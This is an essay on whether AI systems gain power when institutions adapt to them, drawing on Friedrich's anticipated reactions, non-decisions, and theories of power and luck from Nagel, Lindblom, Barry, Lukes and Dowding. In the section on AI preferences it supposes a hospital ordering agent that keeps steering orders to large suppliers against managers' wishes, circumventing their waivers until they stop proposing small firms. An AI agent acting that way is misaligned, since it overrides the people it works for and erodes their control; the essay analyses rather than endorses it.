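# Anticipated reactions: whether AI systems gain influence when institutions adapt to keep them working

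## Friedrich's rule, non-decisions and the question they raise about AI

An anticipated reaction is a response that one party expects from another and adjusts to in advance, so that the response need never occur. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1930s to explain how a parliament or an electorate can shape what officials do without asking them for anything. The idea is relevant to AI because institutions that rely on an AI system may start to arrange their policies, data and work to keep it running. It is unclear whether this would give influence to the system, the company that sells it, somebody else or no one.

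In an invented case, a benefits agency uses an AI system, some years old, to read tick-box claim forms and sort them for caseworkers. A team drafts a plan to add a blank page where claimants could describe their circumstances in their own words, because people with unusual lives fit the boxes badly. Somebody on the team points out that the system reads free text badly and that misread claims would pile up for caseworkers. The team drops the plan before the agency's director hears of it. Neither the system nor anyone else asks the team to do this, and the provider (the company that supplies the system and can change, restrict or withdraw it) never learns of the plan. The agency's records show only that the forms stayed the same.

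The team made an accommodation, which here means a change that an institution makes to its policy, data or work so that an AI system it relies on keeps working. An institution relies on a system when it would lose something it values if the system stopped or worked worse.

### The rule of anticipated reactions

The idea comes from Carl Joachim Friedrich, who taught government at Harvard. In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), he ranked influence next to power among the basic concepts of political science and tried to explain why it is so hard to observe. On his account, most influence changes what people do without any outward sign. Someone guesses how another person or group will react and acts on the guess, so the reaction never happens. When an official chooses a policy, an observer sees only consent, though constraint may have had a good deal to do with the choice.

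Friedrich's main example is a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how far public opinion influenced English foreign policy, Crowe could name one instance in which the public had obliged the Foreign Office to change course, the Venezuela affair. This implied that public opinion counted for very little. Friedrich thought that Crowe was wrong to measure influence by counting reversals. Policymaking officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament would react to different moves, and they did not have to back down because they guessed correctly.

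Lord Grey's conduct before the First World War gave Friedrich a graver example. Grey, the Foreign Secretary, hesitated to make clear what Britain would do if war came. He believed that the Liberal public would not accept a promise to fight Germany alongside France and Russia, and that a cabinet that made one would fall. Poincaré, the French president at the time, and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war. Crowe thought the policy a grave error. Friedrich reports that considered opinion in his own day agreed with Crowe, but also agreed with Grey that the cabinet would have fallen. If they were right, the Liberal public helped bring on the war through a protest it never had to make. A group can evidently have great influence over a decision and get nothing it wants from it. The example depends on the claim that the cabinet would have fallen, for which Friedrich offers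 the weight of opinion but no document.

He drew his rule from these cases. If we see somebody in a political setting reverse an earlier decision or action even once, and we can trace the reversal to a particular individual or group, then the whole setting is "likely to be permeated by the influence of" that individual or group.

This rule describes how influence works and also lets us infer unseen influence from a visible event. A reversal happens when officials misjudge how a party will react, or don't try to predict it. It is evidence that the party will react and that officials give way when it does, and officials who know this have good reason to anticipate the reaction next time. Crowe took the single instance as a sign that the public hardly mattered, but on Friedrich's reading it is evidence that the public mattered all the time.

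The inference is limited because the number of reversals depends on how badly officials guess as well as on how much influence the other party has. A strong party whose wishes everybody knows may therefore cause fewer reversals than a weak and erratic one. A record with no reversals fits perfect anticipation and complete indifference equally well. One reversal could also be a fluke, and the inference depends a good deal on the word "likely". Friedrich's account of Foreign Office officials deliberating about what Parliament would think is better evidence than the rule provides. We would also want evidence from the benefits agency about what people considered before they acted.

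Friedrich held the idea for decades. Chapter 11 of *Man and His Government* (1963) is titled "Influence and the Rule of Anticipated Reactions" and comes between chapters on rulership and political authority.

Friedrich's 1937 account does not readily apply to AI, because his first axiom about power is that it presupposes two or more human beings, ordinarily a group with common objectives. He writes that a house, a love affair or an idea is not power by itself, but each can become an instrument of power once somebody finds people who value it enough to obey orders in return. In his rule, too, the influence behind a reversal belongs to an individual or a group. On these terms, an AI system can be an instrument of power, as a house can, but cannot hold power itself. Saying that the benefits agency yielded to its system therefore extends Friedrich's account, and the extension needs a justification.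 Staying within the axiom would mean looking for a person who can use the agency's dependence on the system to obtain obedience.

### Non-decisions

Friedrich's rule took on new importance in the 1960s, in a long argument about who ran American towns. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by looking at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He considered the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. Different people led in each area, so he concluded that influence in the city was dispersed.

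Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) argued in *Two Faces of Power* that this method could reveal only one side of power. The first face is the familiar kind, in which A openly takes part in a decision that harms B. In the second, A takes part only by sustaining values and rules of procedure that help keep certain issues out of public view. Those issues never come to a vote, so a researcher who studies votes will miss this kind of power.

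Bachrach and Baratz used Friedrich's rule to make the point in a footnote about New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee. The Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents, neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Dahl inferred that the commission had almost no power, but also remarked that Lee was particularly skilful at estimating what it would support. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission, or whatever it represented, might be so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would object to. They claimed only that this reading was as plausible as Dahl's. They seem right to claim no more than that, since the commission's inaction is consistent with both readings. Baldwin thinks the critics treated Dahl unfairly, because they attacked one of six measures of influence in his book, which also discusses issues that never reached the point of decision.

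A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) discussed non-decisions at greater length and described them in two ways, only the first of which requires anyone to act. Early in the article, non-decision-making is the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Near the end, it is a situation in which dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision.

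This difference matters for AI because a system that sorts claim forms does not manipulate a community's values, yet an agency's dependence on it could well be one of the settled facts that stop a complaint from progressing. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that the concept conflates covert control with a more general bias in how a community works. Disputes over how to detect a non-decision also bear on whether reliance on AI keeps policies off the agenda.

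Anticipation is one way non-decisions come about. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* describes the general form, in which the weaker party makes no demand on the stronger, either to avoid a confrontation or for fear of sanctions. Bachrach and Baratz took their own example from a study of a small town, called Springdale in the study. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that most of its leaders had no professional training. Bachrach and Baratz grant that the administrators decided to keep quiet. The town's leaders, however, never made a decision about the grievances, and they may have sustained this state of affairs without knowing it. Bachrach and Baratz had already written in 1962 that people who dominate may be unaware of it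 because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

The benefits agency fits this pattern, but not neatly. When the team dropped its plan, it decided not to act, which Bachrach and Baratz expressly distinguish from a non-decision. The non-decision happened a level above the team, where the director never considered whether claimants should be able to write freely. A caseworker who has known for years that the boxes serve some people badly, but says nothing because everyone knows what the system can read, would be even closer to the Springdale case.

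### When the expected reaction is a failure

Grey feared a protest, while the benefits team feared a backlog. Institutions mostly expect events of the second kind from an AI system. The system may fail on some inputs, give worse results overall, or go down for a day, or its provider may retire it and leave users with one that behaves differently.

These events have different causes, and they count as reactions in different senses. Failures and worse results follow from how the system handles what people feed into it, and nobody chooses them at the time. Retirement is a business decision, so an agency that adjusts to the prospect of it is anticipating what people in a company may do, which is the ordinary kind of anticipated reaction Friedrich had in mind. An outage can resemble either a failure or a retirement, depending on whether a fault or a person caused it.

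Some of these expectations also push an institution away from the system. An agency that worries that its system will be retired may train its staff to sort claims by hand, or write its rules so that any system could handle them, and so rely less on the system it has. Accommodation tends to have the opposite effect. It can raise the exit cost, which is what the institution would lose by giving up or replacing the system, including the time and skill needed to do so. If the benefits agency lets go of the staff who used to read letters from claimants, the next team that plans a blank page will have a stronger reason to drop the plan.

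Another difference from the Foreign Office case is that the Liberal public would have objected to Grey's policy itself. The system's error rate rises when free text comes in, whatever the text is for, and no argument or apology will lower it. But the agency can find out in advance how bad the errors would be by running a few hundred old letters through the system and counting the mistakes, whereas Grey could learn for certain what the public would do only by making the announcement.

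So institutions should find it easier to correct a wrong guess about a machine than a wrong guess about a public, though they may not bother to. Bachrach and Baratz suggested a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for someone who grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then learns that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish him. Something similar could happen quite often with AI systems, because people may still believe a system cannot do something after that system has been replaced. The benefits agency might keep avoiding free text for years after its provider had installed a version that reads it well.

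Friedrich's inference from reversals also applies to such cases, but it does not identify an influential party. Suppose that the agency had once added a box for comments on housing costs, seen errors rise, and removed the box six weeks later. That reversal would make it more likely that the agency adapts other forms, letters and rules in the same way, and a researcher would know where to start looking. The researcher could trace the removal to an error rate, and from there to the provider, to the officials who bought the system, or to the manager who set a daily target for claims.

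### Influence, power, leverage and threat

People often use these four words for one another, and a good part of the disagreement about AI comes from doing so.

In the broadest sense, influence is any effect, intended or not, that one party or thing has on what another does. The system influenced the agency in that sense, as a flood in the records room would have. Bachrach and Baratz use the word more narrowly, for cases where one person causes another to change course without a tacit or overt threat of severe deprivation.

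The meaning of power is disputed, and each view on AI relies on its own definition. Under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, A has power over B when the two are in conflict over values or a course of action and B complies for fear that A will take away something B values more than what B would gain by defying A. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun is irrelevant and the sentry has exercised no power.

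They add four conditions that a threatened sanction must meet before it gives anyone power. The person under threat must know what the other expects, regard the sanction as a real loss, mind that loss more than the loss that comes with complying, and believe that the threat is not idle. The benefits team meets the last three conditions rather well, because a backlog is a loss, the team minds it more than it minds tick boxes, and nobody doubts that the system will misread the text. The first condition fails because nobody communicated an expectation. There is also no conflict of values, since the system has nothing at stake in the form's design. For the agency, the situation is much like yielding to power, except that nobody on the other side wanted anything.

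Dahl's later definition leads to the same result more directly. In 1957 Dahl had written that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, and Baldwin points out that "get" already suggests a purpose. In 1976, after a book by Dahl's student Jack Nagel, Dahl rewrote the definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour. Dahl thought the chief advantage of this change was that it made Friedrich's rule easier to take into account, since A's preferences can affect B even when A does nothing. But the benefits team was responding to an error rate, not a preference, so the case would be different if the AI system had preferences about forms.

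Bachrach and Baratz give a reason to be careful about loosening these definitions to include the AI system. They criticised the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who had written that to have power is to be taken into account in what others do. In that sense, even a farmer who sells a thousandth of one percent of the wheat supply is taken into account very slightly by every other buyer and seller. A researcher who uses such a definition will find power spread widely wherever he looks, because the definition settles the question before the research starts. It would give power to the benefits agency's AI system, but also to the postal service and the winter flu season, since the agency takes account of all three.

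Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions by making one's conduct depend on what the other party does. A threat is a commitment to make the other party worse off if it does not comply, when one would not otherwise do so. In the invented case, if the provider hears of the plan and writes that it will improve the reading of free text only if the agency signs for another five years, it has leverage. It has not made a threat, because it did not owe the agency the improvement. The provider does make a threat if it writes that it will slow down the existing service unless the agency signs, when slowing the service would cost it money and have no benefit except to make the agency sign. If it writes that the system will misread free text whether or not the agency signs, it has given a warning, and the agency makes no concession if it then drops its plan.

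In the original case nobody sets terms, so there is influence without leverage or threat. But the agency has revealed something about how much it will give up to keep the system running, and a provider that noticed might be able to use this later. The section on leverage uses a numerical model to work out when.

### Four views and three disputed points

People who agree on every fact about the benefits agency could still describe it differently. Those who count unintended influence as power would say the agency's habit of deferring to what the system can read is enough to qualify. Others would call it luck or constraint, because the system's limits happen to help some people and hinder others, as a river does for people building a road, without anyone exercising power. Some might instead attribute the power to people and firms, such as the provider or the officials who chose the software.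 Others might set aside the question of power because reliance changes what the agency does for its claimants whether or not anyone holds power over it.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions, which evidence cannot settle. The rest depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether institutions reshape their data and work around AI systems or more often replace a system that gets in their way. If accommodation is rare, all four views lose most of their interest. The second is whether accommodation keeps policies off the agenda, as it did with the blank page, or only changes how an institution carries out policies it would have adopted anyway. The third is whether accommodation gives anyone leverage. A yes would most help those who place the power with providers. Those who care about what reliance does to institutions could accept a no and keep nearly all their claims.

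## The view that unintended influence is power

In the invented case, the benefits agency changed its plans because of an AI system that did nothing to cause this and had no wishes about the form. Several well-known writers on power hold that a person or group can have power over others without acting or meaning to affect anyone, as long as the others adjust, so the system's inaction would not trouble them. They would have more difficulty with its lack of wishes, because most of their definitions only make sense if whoever has the power wants something.

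### Nagel's definition

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl treated power as a relation between people that must meet certain conditions. Nagel, in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968), objected to the conditions that the power holder must take some positive action and that an observer must be able to demonstrate a connection between the power holder and the person influenced. These conditions exclude anticipated reactions. The Citizens Action Commission in New Haven took no action against Mayor Lee's proposals, so on Dahl's conditions it had no power over them, however carefully Lee guessed what it would accept. At this stage Nagel proposed a fairly modest remedy, which was to change the economist John Harsanyi's existing extension of Dahl's concept so that it directly included anticipated reactions.

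Nagel went further in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), defining a power relation as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The actor doesn't have to do anything, because a preference can have effects through what other people believe about it. The actor doesn't have to intend anything either, because preferring an outcome only means ranking it above another, which someone can do without planning to bring it about.

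Suppose a cook leaves mushrooms out of the soup because her employer dislikes them. He has never mentioned it, doesn't know she has noticed, and would be embarrassed to learn that the rest of the household goes without mushrooms because of him. On Nagel's definition, he has power over what goes into the soup, because the mushrooms would be in it if he liked them. Suppose the cook also avoids tomatoes because the acid damages her iron pan. The pan restricts her as firmly as her employer does, but on this definition it has no power over her because it has no preference about tomatoes.

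The causal requirement rules out some other cases. If the cook leaves out mushrooms because they are expensive, her employer gets the soup he likes, but his taste didn't cause it. If she leaves them out because she thinks he dislikes them, when in fact he loves them, the soup depends on her belief about his preference rather than on the preference itself.

In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin lists three reasons Nagel gave for why researchers found it attractive to treat power as causation. Ordinary ideas about power resemble ideas about causes, causal definitions are less likely to be circular, and researchers can borrow methods developed for studying causes in general. Explanations based on anticipated reactions can be circular. If the only evidence of the employer's dislike is the missing mushrooms, we can't also use his dislike to explain why they are missing.

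Nagel also insisted that anyone who uses a causal concept of power must specify whose behaviour it covers and in what respect. His reason, quoted in Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, is that "X has power" may seem sensible, while "X causes", with nothing after it, is nonsense. The claim that AI systems have power over institutions is incomplete in the same way. In the benefits case, the behaviour is that of the form-design team, and the outcome is a form with no blank page.

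Baldwin notes that a causal concept of power need not mention intentions. The sociologist Max Weber's well-known definition did, by making power the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates to steer the American economy, the effects usually spread around the world, and a causal concept can count those effects as power too. But if we drop preferences as well as intentions, power is just one thing causing an actor to behave differently. The benefits agency's system would then have power, and so would the iron pan. Nagel's definition avoids this result only because it refers to preferences.

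### Lindblom and automatic punishment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known example of power without action. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a privileged position in market democracies because governments need firms to invest and hire but cannot order them to. An official who understands this will look after business without anyone having to bribe, deceive or pressure them.

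Readers could still take the book to be about bargaining. The July 1978 review in The New York Review of Books described businessmen who can and do threaten poor performance if they don't get what they want, and political rulers who negotiate with them and sometimes refuse. If the book described only this kind of bargaining, we wouldn't need a new account of power, because almost any definition of power already covers threats.

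Lindblom's essay "The Market as Prison" (1982) describes how businesses can influence a government without threatening it. Suppose a government proposes to make firms pay a larger share of the country's taxes. Each firm looks at its own expected profits and postpones a factory or leaves some jobs vacant. Unemployment rises and voters blame the government. No firm has to be trying to defeat the tax, or even to know that other firms are cutting back, because the punishment results from their separate decisions. If officials foresee this, they drop the proposal, and the firms then have no reason to cut back.

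This mechanism works through what officials believe. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* distinguishes structural power, which comes from investment decisions, from instrumental power, which is business's capacity for political engagement. It argues that an account of structural power must include policymakers' perceptions, since policymakers may rule out a reform if they think it will hurt investment. They might be wrong, but they won't find out if they never try the reform.

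Real cases rarely fit Lindblom's model exactly. Good Authority illustrates his idea with Jacob Wallenberg, Sweden's leading industrialist, who told the Financial Times before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Wallenberg may have been honestly forecasting the market's automatic punishment, trying to influence the election, or both. If Swedish politicians had retreated, it would have been hard to tell whether they feared the market or had listened to Wallenberg.

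The punishment also seems to leave governments more freedom than the word "prison" implies. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, grant that all capitalist states have to worry about investment and international competition, but they point out that countries with Social Democratic histories, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income and provide welfare differently from others. They conclude that institutions and past political choices affect how much power owners of capital have. The comparison can't show how many reforms officials in either group abandoned, but it counts against any strong claim that markets dictate policy.

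The benefits case closely resembles Lindblom's 1982 model, and is a purer example in one respect, because nobody gave an interview about what would happen to free text. But the punishment in Lindblom's model consists of decisions by people who want profits, such as postponing a factory to avoid a loss. A system that misreads a letter isn't protecting itself from anything.

Lindblom's prison metaphor does not settle who has the power, either. A prison, leaving aside its warders, can confine someone without having power over him. The essay explains why governments avoid certain policies, but a further argument is needed to show that owners of capital have power over governments.

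### Barry's parity argument

The political theorist Brian Barry supplied one. Barry (2002), in *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, asked whether people who own or manage capital have power over government even if we never observe them doing anything. He compared them with voters and consumers, whose power hardly anybody disputes. With some examples filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Voters have power over the politicians they elect, and consumers have power over producers.
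2. They have this power even when they do nothing to use it. A minister abandons an unpopular plan before anyone has voted against it, and a carmaker abandons an ugly design before anyone has refused to buy it.
3. Owners of capital are in the same position with governments. A finance minister abandons a tax before anyone has moved any money.
4. Any analysis of power that includes voters and consumers must therefore include owners of capital. Any good reason for leaving out owners of capital is an equally good reason for leaving out voters and consumers.

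This is an argument about consistency, so it doesn't prove that owners of capital have power. Someone could accept every comparison and conclude that none of the three groups has any. They would then have to deny that elections give voters power over governments, and Barry was relying on his readers being unwilling to do that.

The third step is more open to criticism. Each voter has one vote and a constitutional right to use it, whereas a few unelected people own much of the capital. These differences are important, but they seem to affect whether the power of capital is legitimate, not whether it exists. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) replied to the political scientist Keith Dowding, who attributes much of what capitalists get to luck. Barry argued that only ad hoc and arbitrary limits on the concept of power could exclude capitalists, and that the power of voters, which Dowding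 accepts, is by far the most tenuous of the three. This is plausible, because an investor can respond to a single tax in an afternoon, while a voter has one chance every few years to respond to everything a government has done.

The benefits team, like one side in each of Barry's three pairs, gave way before anything had happened. That alone doesn't make AI systems and the institutions that rely on them a fourth pair. Fruit growers also give way in advance when they choose late-flowering trees to avoid frost. Barry defines power as the ability to make other people act, or hold back, as you wish, which excludes frost. He also argued that each of his pairs has a genuine conflict of interest. His argument therefore covers an AI system only if the system wants something at odds with what the institution wants, but it covers the provider much more easily.

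### Lukes and the ability to act otherwise

Steven Lukes, a social theorist known for *Power: A Radical View* (1974), has a broad view of what power includes but a stricter view of who can have it. *Nobody to Shoot?* is a dialogue in which he and Hayward defend opposing positions. Lukes argues that agents can have power they never exercise and power whose effects they don't intend, and that these effects may come from a failure to act. His main example is the shortage of decent housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. In his view, officials who make routine decisions and never notice the shortage are powerful to the extent that they could have relieved it.

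Lukes and Haglund apply the same thinking to business. They argue that owners of capital constrain politicians by pursuing the normal business of capitalism, without any political motive.

This is hard to reconcile with what Lukes writes about housing. He thinks that to the extent that the shortage results from many people pursuing their own interests without coordinating, such as families moving to the suburbs, the explanation is structural and we shouldn't call it power. Lindblom's investors fit that description well. Lukes and Haglund mention that owners also lobby and influence public opinion through the media, and they could say that the owners' power comes from these activities. But then the automatic punishment on its own would be part of the structure. Barry doesn't have this problem, because he attributes power to both consumers and investors, who are equally uncoordinated.

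Lukes holds that agents have power only when they can either act or not act, which he calls a two-way power. Those who cannot do otherwise merely transmit the pressures on them. He insists on this because he ties power to responsibility, and he doesn't want powerful people to escape responsibility by "blaming the system".

His example is the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Pentagon officials hesitated to send combat troops, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. Meanwhile a sheriff in Michigan, Warren Evans, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending supplies and a rescue team. Evans's decision suggests that a rule can look more binding to some officials than to others, though it can't prove that Rumsfeld was free to act, because the two men held very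 different offices. Lukes accepts that deciding who could have acted otherwise takes judgment and will always be contentious. Hayward replies that constraints people could remedy deserve criticism even when no identifiable agent is responsible for them.

*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly defines agents as having power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

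The benefits agency's system fails both tests. Its software and settings determine how it reads a particular letter. Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can get different answers, but a die can also land differently and it has no two-way power. Lukes seems to require something more like an ability to do otherwise for a reason.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps, come closer to this. An agent that orders supplies for a hospital may pick the cheapest firm, then switch when a manager adds that late deliveries would delay operations. Its software may determine each step, but anyone who thinks humans could act otherwise even if every event has a prior cause can't rule out a two-way power on that ground alone. Philosophers have debated the human case for centuries, and AI offers no obvious way to settle it.

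Responsibility is a bigger obstacle. A hospital can retrain, restrict or remove an agent that places bad orders, and can ask it to explain an order. It is much less clear that anyone could blame the agent, or hold it to account like an official who may lose an office or a reputation. On Lukes's view, a director who said that the computer left no choice would be blaming the system, and we should ask whether the director could have replaced it.

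### Whether an AI system has preferences

Nagel's account of power requires an actor with a preference, and Barry's requires someone who wants something. Two features of an AI system might count as a preference or want: the objective developers use to train it, and a stable tendency in its behavior after training.

During training, developers adjust a system so that it does better on some measure, such as the share of claim forms it sorts correctly. The measure is part of the training process, and the finished system need not contain any representation of it, because a system can score well by picking up habits that happened to work on the training examples. The measure is evidence of what the developers wanted, though people sometimes describe it as what the system wants.

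A second objection is that Nagel's definition requires a preference about the outcome, here whether the form has a blank page, while the measure concerns sorting forms. This objection is weaker than it looks, because it would also exclude some of Lindblom's investors. An investor who cuts back after a tax rise may have no opinion about the tax and may not have heard of it. We can still say that the investor would prefer a lower tax, because the tax reduces something the investor wants. By the same reasoning, a system that aimed at accuracy would prefer tick boxes to free text.

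However, the form-reading system does not appear to aim at accuracy, even if it is accurate. It reads each form it is given, and doesn't look for easier forms or change its approach when its error rate rises. If the agency let claimants write freely, the system would make more mistakes and do nothing to avoid them.

A stable tendency is a more promising candidate. Economists often infer preferences from choices, so they would say that someone who regularly takes tea when coffee is available prefers tea. If we applied this method to everything, we would have to say that rivers prefer valleys. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing beliefs and desires to a thing only when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Knowing that the form reader misreads free text already lets the team predict everything they need to, and adding that it dislikes free text would not improve their predictions.

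The hospital's ordering agent could be different. Suppose its orders keep going to large suppliers. When a small firm offers a lower price, the agent rejects it because of its delivery terms. When managers waive those terms, the agent combines several orders into one that is too big for the small firm to fill. Nobody asked for this, and after a few months the managers stop putting small firms forward. Saying that the agent prefers large suppliers does help here, because it lets the managers predict that the agent will find another way to favor them if the current one is blocked. The managers are acting much as Lee did in New Haven when he estimated what the commission would support.

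If a preference is a stable and flexible tendency to bring about one outcome over another, the agent has power, by Nagel's definition, over which firms the managers propose. This would be true even if the agent did not intend to influence the managers and had no information about what they had stopped proposing.

Researchers could test this more directly than they can with people. The provider could retrain a copy of the agent to remove the tendency without changing its skill at ordering, and let the managers work with the copy for a few months. If the managers began to propose small firms again, the tendency was probably a cause of their silence. If they did not, they may have been acting out of habit, or for reasons of their own. Researchers would first need to check that the original agent could read small firms' catalogues, because if it couldn't, the managers were working around an inability,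 as the benefits team was.

Some people will object that a tendency isn't a preference unless the system minds how things turn out. Nagel was writing about people and organisations, so he had little reason to separate ranking outcomes from caring about them. A ranking alone seems enough to explain what the managers do, because they would adjust to the agent in the same way whether or not it minded. Barry's argument requires more than a ranking, because the agent and the hospital have conflicting interests only if the agent has interests. A tendency to choose large suppliers doesn't show that the agent would be any worse off with small ones.

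The thinner sense also does not specify where the tendency came from. The provider might have trained the agent to favour firms it has contracts with, and the managers would then be deferring to the provider's preference without knowing it. Or the agent might have learned the tendency from ten years of the hospital's own orders, in which case the managers would be deferring to a preference that they or their predecessors used to have.

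## The view that it is luck or constraint, not power

When the benefits team dropped its plan, the provider kept a customer. Several political theorists would call the provider lucky rather than powerful, because it had no part in the team's decision. They would call the AI system a constraint that the agency has to work around. In their view it can't be lucky, because it wants nothing.

### Barry's definitions of luck and decisiveness

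The distinction goes back to Brian Barry. In his 1980 essay "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. Together they make up success, the probability of getting what you want if you try. Barry later argued that if voters have power over governments, investors do too.

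Suppose a committee of three is voting on a skate park, which needs two votes in favour. Ana wants the park. If she stays at home, both of her colleagues have to vote for it, but if she votes, one of them is enough. Her chances depend on how likely each colleague is to vote in favour, assuming they decide independently.

| Chance that each colleague votes in favour | Luck (Ana stays at home) | Success (Ana votes) | Decisiveness |
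| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 18 points |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 18 points |

With hostile colleagues, the chance that both vote for the park is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If Ana votes for it, the park fails only when both oppose it, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. She therefore succeeds 19% of the time, 18 points more than without her vote.

It also adds 18 points when her colleagues are friendly. Ana gets her way about five times as often with friendly colleagues as with hostile ones, and the whole difference is luck. If hostile colleagues became friendly, someone who only counted her victories would wrongly conclude that she had become much more powerful.

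Decisiveness also differs from power, because Ana's rises to 50 points when her colleagues are undecided, although she still has one vote in three. Barry said that an actor has more power the more opposition the actor can overcome. Ana can overcome one opponent but not two, whatever her colleagues think. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful as a result.

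Trying to get something and then getting it doesn't prove that you had power. If both of Ana's colleagues vote for the park, her vote makes no difference. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, call this "action luck", and distinguish it from the brute good luck of someone who does nothing. A provider could have action luck too, if its sales manager wrote to the benefits agency in praise of tick-box forms a week after the team had dropped its plan. The letter would change nothing, but a researcher who found it in the files might well take it for evidence of power.

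### Dowding's systematic luck

Keith Dowding built on Barry's definitions in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991). He holds that only agents, not social structures, have power. He defines outcome power as the ability to bring about an outcome or help to do so. Social power is the narrower ability to bring about outcomes by deliberately changing other people's incentives. Threats, offers, commands and information can all change incentives.

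The benefits team had an incentive to keep the boxes, but nobody had created that incentive to influence the team. So on Dowding's definition, nobody exercised social power over the team, even though it behaved much as it would have under pressure.

Because of how their society is structured, some groups get what they want without acting. Dowding calls them systematically lucky. The phrase sounds like a contradiction, since luck usually suggests chance. In an interview with New Philosopher, Dowding said that luck also depends on how well you do. He thought most people would consider someone who wins $1 million at a thousand to one luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at ten million to one. The example shows that we don't measure luck by improbability alone, but not that we would call a wholly predictable benefit luck, so the term still stretches ordinary usage.

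Dowding's best-known example is owners of capital. Governments have to win elections and tend to think in the short term, which prevents them from moving to a socialist economy, so the owners keep their position without having to defend it. Dowding allows that they may also be powerful. He suggests finding out by seeing whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests, which they could not do if they were only lucky.

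That test is sensible, but it requires someone to challenge the group. Until somebody tries a policy against its interests, a group that is merely lucky may look exactly like one that is holding its power in reserve. Dowding also grants that politicians may leave business alone because they fear it would intervene, in which case they are anticipating a reaction in Friedrich's sense.

Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring from some people's powerlessness that powerful people are stopping them. A large group can fail to get what it wants because each member leaves the work to the others. This is how he explains why the residents of Gary, Indiana, put up with a steelworks' smoke for so long. Claimants whose lives don't fit the benefits agency's boxes have a similar problem acting together, since most of them have never met. Their bad service doesn't by itself show that somebody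 is keeping the blank page from them.

### Intention and voluntary control

The sociologist Dennis Wrong, author of *Power* (1995), also defined power narrowly, as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. *Power* (2005), a set of university lecture notes that uses the same definition, illustrates it with two neighbours. Whenever one steps into the garden, the other goes indoors. An observer concludes that the first neighbour has power over the second and can send him inside at any time. But the first neighbour goes out without his glasses and has never seen anyone there. The notes call the effect influence rather than power, because he did not intend it.

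If the first neighbour would rather be alone, and the second goes indoors because he senses this, Nagel would say that the first has power over who is in the garden, but Wrong would not, because the first still isn't trying to make the second leave.

Wrong's definition leaves some room for anticipated reactions, because people can have a capacity without using it, but he saw several difficulties in attributing power on that basis. One is that a researcher would have to find out what the person intended, because behaviour alone does not show it. Suppose teachers arrive early because their head once sent latecomers home to make an example of them. The head intended and foresaw this effect, so it counts as power even if nobody has been late for years. If the teachers come early only because they mistake the head's shyness for anger, it does not count.

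In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the philosopher Pablo Gilabert contrasts voluntary control over an outcome with water's power to dissolve sugar and a person's power to displace water by accidentally falling into a pond. In social life, on his account, one agent has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to be or act as it intends.

Gilabert's definition is wider than Dowding's in some ways. It covers sheer force, so a jailer has power over a prisoner without changing the prisoner's incentives, and it does not require the power holder's choices to be conscious. It also concerns what an agent can do, whether or not the agent has done it. A provider that could easily make its system read free text may therefore have some power over the agency's forms before it hears of any plan to change them. A single investor has less power over a tax, because one investor can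 seldom decide whether it passes. Investors could have that power if they acted together, but in Lindblom's model they don't act together.

### Whether luck explains anything

Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains nothing. They compare it with fate and God, which people also invoke instead of saying how an advantage arose or why it lasts. They argue that Dowding looks at society at a single moment, when it can seem arbitrary that one person owns a mine and another works in it. They point to John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, where mine owners and miners struggled for years before the miners acquiesced. In their view, people who win an open conflict can then control the agenda, and may eventually get compliance without any visible conflict. A researcher who arrived only at that last stage would find the owners getting what they wanted without trying.

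They make a similar argument about groups that fail to organise. Workers in the United States find it hard to form unions partly because the law gives them little protection against being fired for organising, and companies can prolong a dispute until the workers' resources run out. Dowding would attribute much of the workers' weakness to the difficulty of collective action, but employers and legislators have helped to create that difficulty.

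The complaint about the word "luck" seems a little unfair. Dowding explains outcomes by people's resources, their preferences and the obstacles to acting together, and he uses "luck" to describe the position of the people who benefit. The committee approved Ana's skate park because her colleagues voted for it, and "luck" describes her position, not the cause of the approval. The historical objection is more serious, because if people are lucky now as a result of past power, a researcher who studies only the present will miss that power. Most of the evidence about anticipated reactions concerns the present.

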